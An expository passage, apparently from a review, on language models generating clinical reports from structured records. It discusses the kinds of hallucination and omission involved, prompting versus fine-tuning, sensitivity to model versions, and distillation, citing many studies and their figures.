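Those models are long out of date, and later ones make fewer errors. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, six language-technology experts assessed 100 short texts by Llama 3.3, a model from late 2024, and found unsupported facts in 5% and omissions in 6%. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), a model judge found an average of 0.68 errors per text when GPT-4.1, from 2025, was tested on Kasner and Dušek's five kinds of data. The best models of late 2026 probably make even fewer errors.

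Added content seems to be the most persistent problem. *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems* (Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi, 2024) found that systems based on rules and templates made the fewest errors of meaning, and that language models mainly needed to add less superfluous content.

### Stock phrases and gaps in the record

A cardiologist writes "There is no pericardial effusion" after looking at the pericardium. A language model learns from the finished reports, usually without the images or measurements behind them, so it can learn how often the sentence occurs but not what justified it in each case. *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (2023) lists a similar problem, training texts that contain statements their paired data do not support, among the three main causes of hallucination.

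Outside medicine, Axelsson and Skantze found that GPT-3.5 repeatedly wrote that a person was "survived by" a spouse, child or parent, although the data did not show who had outlived whom. A list of dates and relatives resembles the material of an obituary, where that phrase is common. The model also used the phrase for invented people, so it can't simply have been recalling facts about real ones.

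Invented comparisons have the same origin. Radiologists normally compare a new image with earlier ones, so their reports often contain phrases such as "new from prior exam". *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model writes such phrases when it has nothing to compare. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of MedGemma, a 4-billion-parameter medical model, on chest X-ray reports. One version learned from single images. The other also received the available context, such as the reason for the examination and earlier studies. Both versions then wrote reports without context, and the researchers counted those that contained at least one of 33 expressions such as "unchanged", "worsened" or "compared to".

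| Reports with a temporal expression | Trained without context | Trained with context |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 22.9% | 10.7% |
| Impressions | 43.8% | 25.8% |

The first version's training data contained many comparisons with earlier studies that nothing in the input explained, so it learned to write such comparisons whether or not an earlier study existed. The second version could associate them with the earlier studies, which roughly halved the errors in the findings. Both versions had higher error rates in the impressions, probably because change over time is often what the referring doctor most wants to know.

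The percentages are approximate because the list of expressions includes "increased" and "decreased", which can also describe a single image, as in "increased density". Some of the reports counted may therefore have contained no comparison. The models also worked from images rather than from a record with a field stating that no earlier study was supplied. Such a field should help, but "has worsened" is still a common phrase in descriptions of a weak ventricle.

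### Causes and advice

Narrowed coronary arteries are a leading cause of a weak, enlarged ventricle, so "ischemic cardiomyopathy" often appears in reports with measurements like those in the example. But valve disease, alcohol, infections and inherited conditions can produce the same measurements.

One unsupported statement can also lead to another, because the model's mistakes become part of the text it continues. Once the report contains an unsupported diagnosis of "ischemic cardiomyopathy", a recommendation for coronary angiography becomes much more likely. Because the two statements are consistent, a reader may take the recommendation as a sign that the diagnosis was well founded.

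*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) suggests that errors of this kind are common. The study tested 11 models on seven tasks involving medical reasoning and information retrieval. Physicians traced 64% to 72% of the residual hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or time, rather than to gaps in medical knowledge. The median share of responses free of hallucinations was 51.3% for models with specialized medical training and 76.6% for general models.

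These results don't show what share of errors in clinical reports would be causal or temporal, because the tasks were different and the study also counted statements that were medically wrong regardless of the input. Prompting the model to reason step by step was the most successful remedy in the study, reducing hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. Such reasoning may help a model detect missing evidence, but it cannot determine the state of the coronary arteries from five fields that don't describe them.

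Some errors are unrequested advice, such as the pacemaker that DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed in the Xiamen study. Many radiologists end their impressions with a recommendation, and training chat models to be helpful probably also encourages suggestions.

Advice can be wrong even when the prompt asks for it and supplies the relevant data. In *Performance of GPT-4 for automated prostate biopsy decision-making based on mpMRI*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write reports on 912 men whose prostate scans were suspicious but inconclusive. The model received each man's clinical data, a description of his MRI scan and eight rules for interpreting them, and had to recommend for or against a biopsy. All the men had already had a biopsy, so the researchers knew the right answer.

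GPT-4's advice on whether to have a biopsy was right for 592 men (64.9%). The published counts imply that it recommended a biopsy for 243 of the 433 men without cancer and advised against one for 77 of the 479 with cancer. In a partly different group of 965 men, two existing risk calculators were clearly better than GPT-4 at identifying clinically significant cancers. The calculators scored 0.81 and 0.80, and GPT-4 scored 0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

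Recommendations are therefore safer when a calculator or a fixed guideline rule produces them. A clinician can check the result and add it to the record like any other variable, so the model only has to put it into words.

### Severity words, units and arithmetic

The example record shows that an ejection fraction of 38% is below normal but does not give the cutoff for "severe". To grade severity, the model has to rely on scales from its training data, and guidelines do not all use the same cutoffs.

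The ventricle is even harder to grade because the record does not give the patient's sex. Its diameter of 62 mm is 4 mm above the upper limit for men and 10 mm above the limit for women. "Enlarged" is correct either way, but "mildly enlarged" or "severely enlarged" would be a guess. The developer can either add the patient's sex and a grading scale to the record or tell the model not to grade the enlargement.

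In preliminary tests, Kasner and Dušek found that models also supplied a unit when the data had none. The models usually guessed correctly for temperatures, so readers might not notice, but a wind speed could plausibly be in meters per second or kilometers per hour. The example record includes its units, so "6.2 mm" would need a different cause. Many ultrasound reports give diameters in centimeters, so the model could write "6.2" as those reports would and take "mm" from the record.

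Arithmetic is difficult for a related reason. Unless the model can run a calculator or other code, it predicts the digits of a result as it predicts any other text. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (Eida, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 invented tables of 15 rows each, some of them about patients. Four open-weight models wrote 20 statements per table, such as "all the patients had a systolic blood pressure between 112 and 156". Getting these right requires comparing or counting values across rows.

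For every model, at least 96% of the statements referred only to fields and values in the table. But when the researchers checked the statements for 30 tables per model by hand, only 56% of those by Llama 3.1 8B were true, compared with 96.5% of those by gpt-oss-120B. In such errors, the model uses the right facts but compares or counts them incorrectly, so the prompt rule "Use only the facts in the record" does little to prevent them.

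A record with one value per field requires less counting than a table with 15 rows. But a report on several liver lesions may still require comparison or arithmetic, for example to state that all of them are smaller than 10 mm or that the largest has grown by 20%. Ordinary software can calculate such results before the model writes the report. In the ultrasound example, it could add a field with "4 mm above the limit for men", or replace the number with a severity grade from an agreed scale.

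### Merged and missing facts

Suppose the input records an enlarged left ventricle, with no grade, and moderate mitral regurgitation. A model that writes "The left ventricle is moderately enlarged, with mitral regurgitation" has applied the grade to the ventricle instead of the valve, even though almost every word in the sentence could appear in a correct report. Both "moderately enlarged" and "moderate mitral regurgitation" are common phrases, and a model that compresses several facts into one sentence can easily choose the wrong one.

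Field names affect the risk that correct data will be misread. Axelsson and Skantze found in pilot tests that both GPT-3.5 and human raters often confused the direction of family relationships, such as who was whose mother, so they changed the label "mother" to "has mother". In a clinical record, a field named "mitral regurgitation severity" is similarly safer than one named "severity" whose meaning depends on the line above it.

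Axelsson and Skantze also found that GPT-3.5 made different errors on familiar and unfamiliar data. They created three versions of each set of facts: one with the real names and dates, one with details swapped in from other real people, places and things, and one with invented names. Each version contained 490 facts in total. GPT-3.5 left out 2 facts and misstated 17 in the version with real names and dates. It left out 13 and misstated 9 in the version with invented names.

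A patient's measurements are more like the invented data, because they were not in the model's training data. This may be one reason omissions are so common in clinical text, such as the consultation notes in CREOLA. But this is only a guess, since those notes came from long conversations, and a model can easily leave something out of those.

An omission can mislead even if every sentence in the report is true. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) gives the example of a weather forecast that does not mention a hurricane, which will lead listeners to conclude that none is coming. A cardiologist who reads an ultrasound report with no mention of the mitral valve will probably assume that it works normally. Leaving out a moderate leak therefore has much the same effect as writing "The mitral valve is normal."

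A report can also mislead by omitting a gap in the record. If the record has no entry for pericardial effusion and the report does not state this, the reader may assume that the examiner looked and found none. The reader would then have the same false belief as if the report had included the sentence "There is no pericardial effusion," even though it contains no hallucination. The prompt therefore has to require a sentence about each important gap, as well as forbid the model to fill it.

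### Conflicting values and contradictory reports

Two correct fields can appear to disagree. Suppose the software calculates an ejection fraction of 38% and the cardiologist, judging by eye, estimates 45%. Each entry may accurately record the result of its method. A model that has to write one sentence about the ejection fraction could choose either figure, average them or report both with their methods. Only the last is faithful to the record, unless the hospital has a rule about which method takes priority. The software can apply such a rule before the model receives the record.

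The model can also contradict itself even when its input is consistent. Specialists scored 139 of the prostate reports in Shi and colleagues' study on six criteria from 1 to 5. The reports averaged 4.14 for accuracy and scored above 4.5 for qualities such as completeness and clarity. The paper converts the 4.14 into "82.8%", which is the average score as a percentage of the maximum, not the share of reports that were accurate.

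Shi and colleagues think the lower score was probably due to inconsistencies between the PI-RADS group and the predicted diagnosis, but they did not test this. PI-RADS rates, from 1 to 5, how likely a prostate scan is to show significant cancer. GPT-4 appears to have produced both the group and the diagnosis, as successive steps of its report, so their explanation does not imply that the inputs conflicted. If they are right, entering the radiologist's PI-RADS score as a verified variable would leave the model with one fewer judgment to make, although it could still write a diagnosis that doesn't match the score.

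### Which inferences count as hallucination

Some statements go beyond the wording of the record without going beyond its content. Van Deemter's definitions help to separate these from the others. Let *R* be the record and *T* the report. The symbol ⊨ means that the right-hand side must be true if the left-hand side is, and ⊭ means that this does not hold:

- Hallucination: *R* ⊭ *T* (the report does not follow from the record)
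- Omission: *T* ⊭ *R* (the record does not follow from the report)
- Contradiction: *R* ⊨ not-*T* (the record rules the report out)

The definition of omission is too strict for a long record, since a good report leaves out unimportant details, but it works for five fields that all belong in the text.

A reviewer can apply the definition of hallucination to a sentence by asking whether it could be true of one patient and false of another with an identical record. If so, the sentence needs evidence from outside the record.

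| Statement | What it needs besides the measurements | Could two patients with this record differ? |
|---|---|---|
| "The left ventricle is enlarged." | The normal limits | No |
| "The left ventricle pumps less blood per beat than it should, as a share of its volume." | The definition and normal range of ejection fraction | No |
| "The mitral valve leaks because the ventricle has stretched it." | Images of the valve | Yes |
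| "The patient has heart failure." | The patient's symptoms | Yes |
| "The cause is coronary artery disease." | The patient's history or an examination of the arteries | Yes |

A cardiologist would accept the first two statements from anyone who had seen the record. The other three are reasonable suspicions that a cardiologist might well write after examining the patient, but the model has only the record, so it has no basis for stating them as facts.

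Researchers disagree about how to treat such suspicions. Kasner and Dušek's annotators counted any statement that they could not check against the data as an error. *Beyond Literal Summarization* argues for allowing the inferences that belong to clinical reasoning. Van Deemter leaves open whether information is a hallucination if it is absent from the input but very probable given the input. In a pilot study of advertisements, he and his colleagues encouraged annotators to overlook claims such as "family-friendly atmosphere", because an unhappy customer would struggle to prove them false in court. That standard may suit advertisements, but a claim that is hard to disprove is especially dangerous in a medical report.

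Human writers also rely on unstated assumptions. In *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation*, Onderková and Dušek used software to check statements that people had written about tables, and could verify about 80% of them. They examined 20 doubtful cases by hand. Ten were the software's mistakes, six contained wrong names or values, and four depended on something the table did not state, such as that its last row was a total.

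People also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. In *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition to detect hallucinations in translations, paraphrases and definitions, the annotators were split on 29% to 32% of the items. A hallucination rate from a single reviewer therefore partly reflects how strict that reviewer is.

High probability is a poor standard for adding facts about an individual patient. The best argument for allowing such additions is that a report limited to literal values would leave all the interpretation to its reader. But suppose that 95% of patients with no entry for pericardial effusion really have none. A model that always wrote "There is no pericardial effusion" for these patients would be right 95% of the time, but wrong for every patient who had an effusion, and the sentence matters most for those patients.

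It therefore makes sense to let models make inferences that need only definitions, reference limits or arithmetic. The clinician who signs the report can add a suspected cause or diagnosis, because they have access to the images and the patient's history. Studies should also count the two kinds of inference separately, so that a hospital choosing a model can tell whether a 5% hallucination rate comes mostly from words like "enlarged" or from diagnoses like "ischemic cardiomyopathy".

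## Why zero-shot prompting is used and what it cannot supply

Training could teach a model many of these distinctions. A model trained on a few hundred ultrasound records, each paired with an experienced cardiologist's report, could learn how the department describes an enlarged ventricle and what its doctors write when nobody has looked at the pericardium. Many departments have no such reports, which is the main reason developers use zero-shot prompting.

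### Why reference reports are missing

Some measurements are too new for anyone to have described them in prose. Radiologists usually measure midline shift on the one slice of a brain scan where it looks largest. The software that Heras Rivera and Chen built measures it along the whole midline in three dimensions, so older reports contain nothing comparable. Similarly, wearable devices record sleep every night, but no clinician comments on it. *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (2026) therefore has language models write the guidance from records without any expert text.

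Rare diseases produce few reports, especially outside English. Rouhizadeh, Sandralegar and colleagues (2026), in *The detectability paradox*, collected 1,706 published case reports in French. None carried PubMed's index terms for rare diseases, though some may have described a specific rare disease by name. The paper also cites a review in which English accounted for 56% of clinical text datasets and French, Japanese and Portuguese for only 2%.

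Even where reports exist, privacy rules often keep them inside the hospital. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,173 reports from the internal systems of three Chinese hospitals, which do not make them public. Data-use terms can also restrict researchers. One of the datasets used in *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) is not available even on request. A hospital can often still use its own reports, but an outside developer cannot.

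A dataset may also lack either the reports or the structured data. Many research groups use the BraTS collections of brain-tumor scans to test software that outlines tumors, but the scans came without radiologists' reports. *TextBraTS* (2025) added descriptions that GPT-4o drafted and radiologists corrected. Correcting drafts saves time, but the result is a weaker reference than a report written from scratch, because people tend to accept too much of a draft they are correcting.

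The remaining option is to have clinicians write new reports, which can be slow. *MotionDecipher* (Ma, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an accredited laboratory that analyzes how patients walk. Once the measurements are ready, each report takes 5 to 10 staff hours, including 1 to 4 hours of discussion until the clinicians agree. At that rate, 100 reference reports would take 500 to 1,000 staff hours. An ultrasound report is much shorter, but cardiologists would still have to agree on what a good one contains.

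Without such an agreement, a collection of old reports mostly records individual habits. *Clinical AI in Radiology* notes that reports vary between radiologists in length and format, and *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* says the impression depends heavily on the physician's style. Even the reports that the walking laboratory had discussed at length were incomplete. According to Ma and colleagues, their system brought up clinically relevant findings that those reports did not mention.

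### Chest X-rays and brain tumors

Chest X-rays are the main exception. Two public collections, MIMIC-CXR and IU X-ray, together provide more than 300,000 images with reports, which is why so much research on automatic reporting uses them.

Public collections of scans paired with reports are far less developed for brain tumors. Heras Rivera and Chen had to collect reports on 184 patients from their own hospital. ul Hassan, Adil and colleagues (2026), in *The Diagnosis a Reporter Leaves Unspoken*, wrote structured reports for 121 BraTS scans, which radiologists reviewed, and they plan to publish the reports. Setting aside 39 cases for testing and 50 for calibration left at most 32 for training, so they added cases from another collection. In July 2026, *Multi-LLM Collaborative MRI Report Generation for Visual Instruction Tuning in Brain Oncology* (2026) still described public collections of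 3D scans paired with text as limited, and proposed having several language models write the missing reports together.

Radiologists report on brain tumors every day, but accessible reports are scarce. For *brat*, Wang, Chatterjee and Swinburne (2025) assembled 77,228 brain MRI scans with their reports from a single cancer center in New York. The reports needed editing before training because 94% of them referred to earlier scans, which a model given one scan at a time does not have. GPT-4 rewrote them all for about $1,600. Its annotations were 96% accurate on 50 hand-annotated reports.

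### What fine-tuning needs and prompting does not

Fine-tuning requires reference reports for training and testing, as well as computing power, though no longer very much. Alshamlan fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters to write impressions of brain tumors from structured findings on a single Tesla T4, a modest graphics card from 2018. Larger projects need more text. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a radiology model whose developers first trained it on 20 gigabytes of medical and general text, then fine-tuned it on 800 reports with matching instructions.

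Zero-shot prompting needs none of this. *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, a tutorial for clinicians by Liu, Liu and colleagues, reduces it to three steps: write a specific instruction, add the patient's details and review the output. A cardiologist could draft a prompt like the one for the example record in an afternoon.

Revision is just as quick. If the cardiologists dislike the sentence "The record has no entry for pericardial effusion", they can change the instruction and generate the report again within a minute. With a fine-tuned model, they would have to correct the training reports and repeat the training. A prompt is also its own documentation, whereas details of a training run can get lost. Alshamlan could not report the learning rate, one of the main settings in fine-tuning, because it was missing from the logs.

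A third advantage is that the model doesn't train on the hospital's patients, so it cannot later reproduce details from their reports. This protects old records but not the current patient's, because the prompt contains that patient's values. If an outside company runs the model, the hospital can remove or encrypt the identifying details before sending the prompt, but the company still has to process the measurements.

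Finally, a model prompted zero-shot does not pick up errors from the department's old reports, which is where MedGemma learned to invent comparisons. Fine-tuning can even introduce errors that the training reports do not contain, such as the references to non-existent vertebrae in *Beyond Fluency* (2026). This advantage is partial, though, because a general model has already learned stock phrases from other medical text.

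### Local style and the choice of findings

Liu and colleagues list generic output as the main weakness of zero-shot prompting. A model that has never seen a department's reports will write something like an average of all the reports in its training data, which can be far from local practice. In the experiment on walking reports, Ma and colleagues gave GPT-5, Gemini 3 and two other general models the processed measurements and told them to reason step by step. The results had almost no phrases in common with the laboratory's own reports (0.01 to 0.06 on BLEU, which counts matching sequences of words). They still contained much of the content, scoring 0.60 to 0.72 on a measure of whether they linked the right body part, movement and phase of the step.

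Better instructions can close most of such a gap. *From Prompt Optimization to Multi-Dimensional Credibility Evaluation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this on liver MRI reports from a hospital in Chongqing, China. The models received the findings as free text, not as a table, and wrote the diagnostic conclusions. The researchers scored these from 0 to 1 against the radiologists' own conclusions. General text similarity makes up 40% of the score, the share of the radiologist's diagnostic terms that appear makes up 20%, and the order of the diagnoses makes up 40%.

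| Prompt | Kimi-K2 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Role only ("You are a radiologist ...") | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Role and short task description | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Role, short task description and 3 examples | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Full instructions, no examples | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Full instructions and 25 examples | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The first three rows come from 15,127 reports and the last two from 5,000 of them, so small differences between the two groups of rows mean little. Full written instructions did about as well as a short prompt with three examples. The examples mainly made the text more similar to the hospital's own. Increasing the number of examples from 0 to 25 raised Kimi-K2's similarity score from 0.68 to 0.74, but its score for diagnostic terms only from 0.70 to 0.73.

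The hospital could write good instructions because it already knew its conventions. The prompt sorts diagnoses into five ranks, from malignant tumors to minor findings such as kidney cysts. It also lists items the model must check and requires one line per diagnosis. With these rules and no examples, DeepSeek-V3 put the right diagnosis first in 75% of reports, compared with 22% for the short task description. A department introducing a new kind of report has no conventions to write down. Its cardiologists would first have to decide, for example, whether a trivial valve leak belongs in the report and whether the ejection fraction always comes first.

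Conventions also differ between hospitals. On 1,009 reports from another hospital, the full instructions without examples scored lower, at 0.62 for Kimi-K2 and 0.65 for DeepSeek-V3. Adapting the terms and the ranking to that hospital raised the scores to 0.70 and 0.69, and adding 25 local examples raised both to 0.77.

The size of the gain from the adapted terms is uncertain, because the researchers also began to accept synonyms when they scored the adapted prompts. DeepSeek-V3's similarity score stayed the same to four decimal places after the change. That would be very unlikely if the model had written new texts, so the researchers may have rescored the old ones or copied a number by mistake. The gain from local examples is more reliable, since both of the results being compared use the newer scoring.

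A model also may not know which terms a specialty considers standard. When Cheng and colleagues used zero-shot prompts to have 44 models find and classify non-standard terms in breast ultrasound reports, average accuracy was 38% for open-weight models and 46% for commercial ones. A short glossary in the prompt is therefore safer than an instruction to "use standard terminology". A hospital that works in another language needs its own glossary because, as *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out, translation alone does not adapt a report's terms and structure.

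### Phrasing uncertainty

Clinicians use expressions such as "possible", "probable" and "cannot be excluded" to tell their colleagues how sure they are. These expressions have no fixed meaning, and whether a reader treats one as a reason for another scan depends on local habit.

The liver prompt shows how hard it is to state such habits as a rule. It forbids "speculative conclusions", but its sample report describes one lesion as "suggestive of HCC" and says that metastasis in some enlarged lymph nodes "cannot be excluded". A radiologist would see no conflict, because these are normal ways to express a justified suspicion. The instruction alone doesn't indicate that the hospital accepts such wording, so a model given only that might leave out the lymph nodes or state the cancer as a fact.

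With verified variables, the department can avoid part of the problem by recording certainty in a separate field. The examiner might choose between "definite", "probable" and "possible", and the prompt would give the exact phrase for each. The clinicians still have to agree on when to use "probable", but the model no longer has to infer how sure the examiner was.

### Sensitivity to the wording of the prompt

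In the liver study, adding the short task description to the role made both models worse. Kimi-K2's score fell from 0.58 to 0.51 and DeepSeek-V3's from 0.43 to 0.22. This is surprising because the description contained reasonable advice, including the ban on speculation. The ban may have led DeepSeek-V3 to leave out diagnoses, since the share of the radiologists' diagnostic terms in its conclusions fell from 45% to 18%, but this is a guess.

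Changing a prompt's phrasing or the order of its information can affect a model's performance even when the meaning stays the same. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites earlier research in which the performance of clinical models varied by 8% to 50% with phrasing and by 5% to 18% with order. Stronger models vary much less. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) tested four wordings of the same prompt on several models. For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, each model's answers agreed almost perfectly across the wordings (0.96 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement), while weaker open models often changed their answers.

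Those experiments tested medical decisions, and a report offers many more opportunities for small differences. The results still suggest that the problem is shrinking for hospitals that use the best commercial models, although stable answers can be wrong. The problem remains serious for hospitals that run a small model on their own computers to protect patient data.

### Changes between model versions

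A prompt that works well today may work less well after a model update. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* warns that commercial providers may change a model so that it responds differently to the same input, and recommends that laboratories record the model version and retest after each substantial update.

A new model version can perform better on average and still make mistakes that the old version did not. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of five small open-weight models and counted "negative flips", questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one got wrong. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 121 and 296, and each new version failed between 17 and 40 of those its predecessor had solved. A model's low confidence did not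 fully explain which problems flipped. In a hospital, the equivalent would be a new version that writes better reports overall but mishandles a type of record that the old version handled well.

Updates do not always raise the average score either. With the same prompts, Wang and colleagues' liver reports scored 0.763 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.756 for the newer V3.1 and 0.743 for R1, a related model built for step-by-step reasoning. The differences are small, but a hospital that switched from V3 to either of the others would not have improved its reports. A hospital can keep an open-weight model unchanged for years, whereas the provider of a commercial model decides when to withdraw an old version.

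### What better prompting cannot fix

The researchers in Chongqing found that their task description made the results worse by comparing the output with thousands of conclusions written by radiologists. A department without reference reports would have had two sets of fluent texts and nothing to score them against. It would have the same problem when testing a glossary, a new rule about uncertainty or a model update. Clinicians can read and rate a sample, as three senior physicians did for the open-ended tasks in the breast ultrasound study, but they cannot do this for thousands of reports after every small change.

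Some of these difficulties belong to prompting, and others would trouble any method:

| Difficulty | Does it remain with fine-tuning or templates? |
|---|---|
| Local style and terms | Yes. Somebody has to define them, in a style guide, training reports or fixed sentences. |
| Choice and order of findings | Yes, until the clinicians agree on rules. |
| Wording of uncertainty | Yes, for the same reason. |
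| Sensitivity to the prompt | Mostly no. Templates have no prompt, and a fine-tuned model usually depends less on its wording. |
| Changes between versions | Not with templates or with a model that the hospital keeps unchanged. |
| No reference to measure against | Yes. |

A department with no reference reports therefore gains little by rejecting zero-shot prompting for stylistic reasons. A programmer writing templates instead would have to ask the cardiologists the same questions about valve leaks and "probable" findings. Zero-shot drafts may help the cardiologists answer them, because objecting to a finished report is easier than describing a good one in advance.

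### The bilingual study

To measure how much examples improve on a zero-shot prompt, researchers need both structured records and reference reports for the same patients. Rouhizadeh and colleagues at the University of Geneva had only the reports, so they created the records from those reports.

Their collection contains 4,212 reports, half in English and half in French. Most are case reports from medical journals, with 1,706 in each language. The other 800 are medical transcripts, such as discharge letters, follow-up notes and radiology reports. The 400 English transcripts came from a public website, and the French ones are machine translations that bilingual medical students reviewed. One language model extracted the clinical facts from each report into a simulated health record. Another then wrote the report again from that record alone, either zero-shot or with three examples of a record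 and its report. The researchers used a fifth of the collection to choose their settings and tested on the rest.

They compared the results with the original reports using ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words:

precision = matching words / words in the generated report

recall = matching words / words in the reference report

ROUGE-1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "There is moderate mitral regurgitation." The incorrect sentence "There is severe mitral regurgitation" shares four of its five words, so precision, recall and ROUGE-1 are all 0.8. The correct paraphrase "The mitral valve leaks moderately" shares only "mitral" and scores 0.2. This is an extreme case, but *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) leaves out word-overlap measures because earlier studies had found that they agree less well with experts.

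Rouhizadeh and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models, some of them with different reasoning settings, for a total of 15 configurations. These are the ROUGE-1 scores for five of them and the mean of all 15:

| Model | Zero-shot | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion parameters, no reasoning | 0.63 | 0.62 |
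| MediPhi | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Mean of 15 configurations | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The mean gain of 0.04 is modest, equal to 28 more matching words if a generated report and its reference both have 700 words. ROUGE-1 doesn't distinguish medical facts from turns of phrase among these words. The choice of model mattered more, since Phi-4 scored higher without examples than the average configuration did with them. Medical training didn't guarantee quality, since MediPhi, a medical model, scored low. On a sample of 50 reports, GPT-5 scored 0.72 with examples, only slightly more than Phi-4.

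The examples helped more with the varied transcripts than with the case reports. Zero-shot outputs scored 0.81 for case reports and 0.71 for transcripts on BERTScore, which compares meaning instead of exact words. Three examples raised the transcript score by about 8%. The researchers suggest that the models had already learned to write case reports because journals follow a common guideline. Some of these articles may also have been in the training data, since all of them are freely available online. Hospital reports in a local format are more like the transcripts, so examples would probably help a hospital more than they helped on average in the study.

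The study's main weakness is that its simulated records were extracted from the same reports that served as references. Each record therefore listed the facts that the human author had chosen to mention, possibly in the author's own words. The model didn't have to decide which findings to include, which is one of the hardest parts of zero-shot reporting. A real record would contain measurements that the doctor would leave out and lack things that the doctor knew from talking to the patient. The extraction must have lost some facts, which would lower the scores, but overall the design favors high scores. The comparison between zero-shot and few-shot prompting is fairer because both received the same records.

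Nine experts, four of them certified physicians and the others still in training, also rated 100 reports against their records for accuracy, fluency and completeness. A quarter of the reports were human-written controls. The generated reports averaged about 4.6 out of 5. The lowest average was 4.0, for the fluency of the French transcripts, probably because the originals were machine translations. The published ratings are broken down by language and document type but not by prompting method, so they don't show whether clinicians would notice the benefit of examples. As Rouhizadeh and colleagues acknowledge, an average rating doesn't distinguish a trivial inaccuracy from a dangerous omission.

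In a separate test, the same experts judged whether a person or Phi-4 had written each of 100 reports. They were right 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A small classifier that the researchers trained on the two kinds of text was right 98% of the time. Rouhizadeh and colleagues conclude that human oversight alone is no longer a reliable safeguard against AI errors or misuse, and that hospitals need automatic detection.

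The result supports this conclusion for misuse, such as passing off a generated report as a physician's own, but it is much weaker evidence about errors. A clinician who reviews a draft already knows that a model wrote it and must check whether each statement agrees with the record. The experts in the authorship test did not have that task. The classifier cannot do it either, because it detects a model's typical vocabulary, which is the same in a correct report and a false one.

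## Adapting a model when reference reports are few or absent

A department that finds zero-shot prompting too crude can adapt the model in several ways, which differ mainly in how many expert-written reports they need. Distillation needs none, and cycle training needs old reports but not the records they were written from. Few-shot prompting needs a handful of records paired with their reports, and fine-tuning usually needs at least a hundred such pairs.

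### Training a small model on a large model's reports

In distillation, a large model (the teacher) writes reports from real records, and a small model (the student) trains on the pairs of records and reports. Nobody has to write a report by hand, and the student is small enough to run on a hospital's own computers.

*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* tested this on the five kinds of data that Kasner and Dušek had used, for which no reference texts exist. None involves clinical reporting, and the closest is a set of charts of public statistics, such as the share of people in Thailand vaccinated against COVID-19.

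Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent compared three versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The first received only a zero-shot prompt. The second was trained on WebNLG, a collection of about 40,000 pairs of encyclopedia facts and human-written text. WebNLG is out-of-domain for most of the five tasks. The third was trained on texts written by a 32-billion-parameter teacher model. For four of the five tasks, the best teacher had itself been trained on WebNLG.

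The researchers had only 100 records of each kind for the teacher to describe, so they created more by removing different combinations of fields and by changing some values or swapping them between records. An ice hockey record has eight blocks of data, which gives 2⁸ − 1 = 255 versions, so 100 games became 25,500 training examples before any swapping. This worked better than collecting more data. Students trained on 500 real records without extra versions made more errors overall than the best students trained on 100 records with them.

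A model judge, GPT-5.1, counted the errors in 100 texts of each kind. It did not count omissions as errors, so in a separate test it estimated how much of the important content each text covered. The table gives the average number of errors per text, with coverage in brackets.

| Type of text | Zero-shot | Trained on WebNLG | Distilled | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entries | 0.74 (91%) | 0.37 (90%) | 0.10 (93%) | 0.09 (92%) |
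| Ice hockey summaries | 1.38 (74%) | 1.49 (63%) | 0.03 (77%) | 0.02 (78%) |
| Weather forecasts | 6.10 (46%) | 16.66 (29%) | 2.01 (40%) | 1.86 (46%) |
| Phone descriptions | 1.22 (60%) | 2.16 (55%) | 0.65 (75%) | 0.49 (76%) |
| Chart captions | 2.11 (50%) | 2.61 (39%) | 0.36 (49%) | 0.43 (61%) |

The distilled model made far fewer errors than the other two small versions and came close to its teacher. The share of hockey summaries with at least one error fell from 73% with zero-shot prompting to 2%, and the share of chart captions fell from 87% to 28%. Training on WebNLG alone helped only with encyclopedia entries, which resemble the training data. It made the weather forecasts much worse, partly because they became six times as long.

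Song and colleagues conclude that distillation does not reduce errors by leaving content out. This is true of three kinds of text, but in the weather forecasts and chart captions the distilled model covered slightly less content than the zero-shot version. That loss is too small to explain most of the fall in errors.

The results in the distilled column are also somewhat too favorable, because the researchers chose the best version of the student for each kind of text partly by its errors on the same test texts. But one version, trained on a mixture of reduced and altered records, beat zero-shot prompting on all five kinds. Three of the researchers also annotated 240 texts by hand, and the distilled model again made the fewest errors of the small models on every kind of data.

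### What the student inherits

A student model picks up its teacher's faults as well as its strengths. Without training on WebNLG, the 32-billion-parameter teacher wrote hockey summaries with an average of 0.54 statements per text that could not be checked against the data. Its students averaged between 0.54 and 0.77. After training on WebNLG, the teacher wrote summaries about half as long with almost no such statements, and so did its students.

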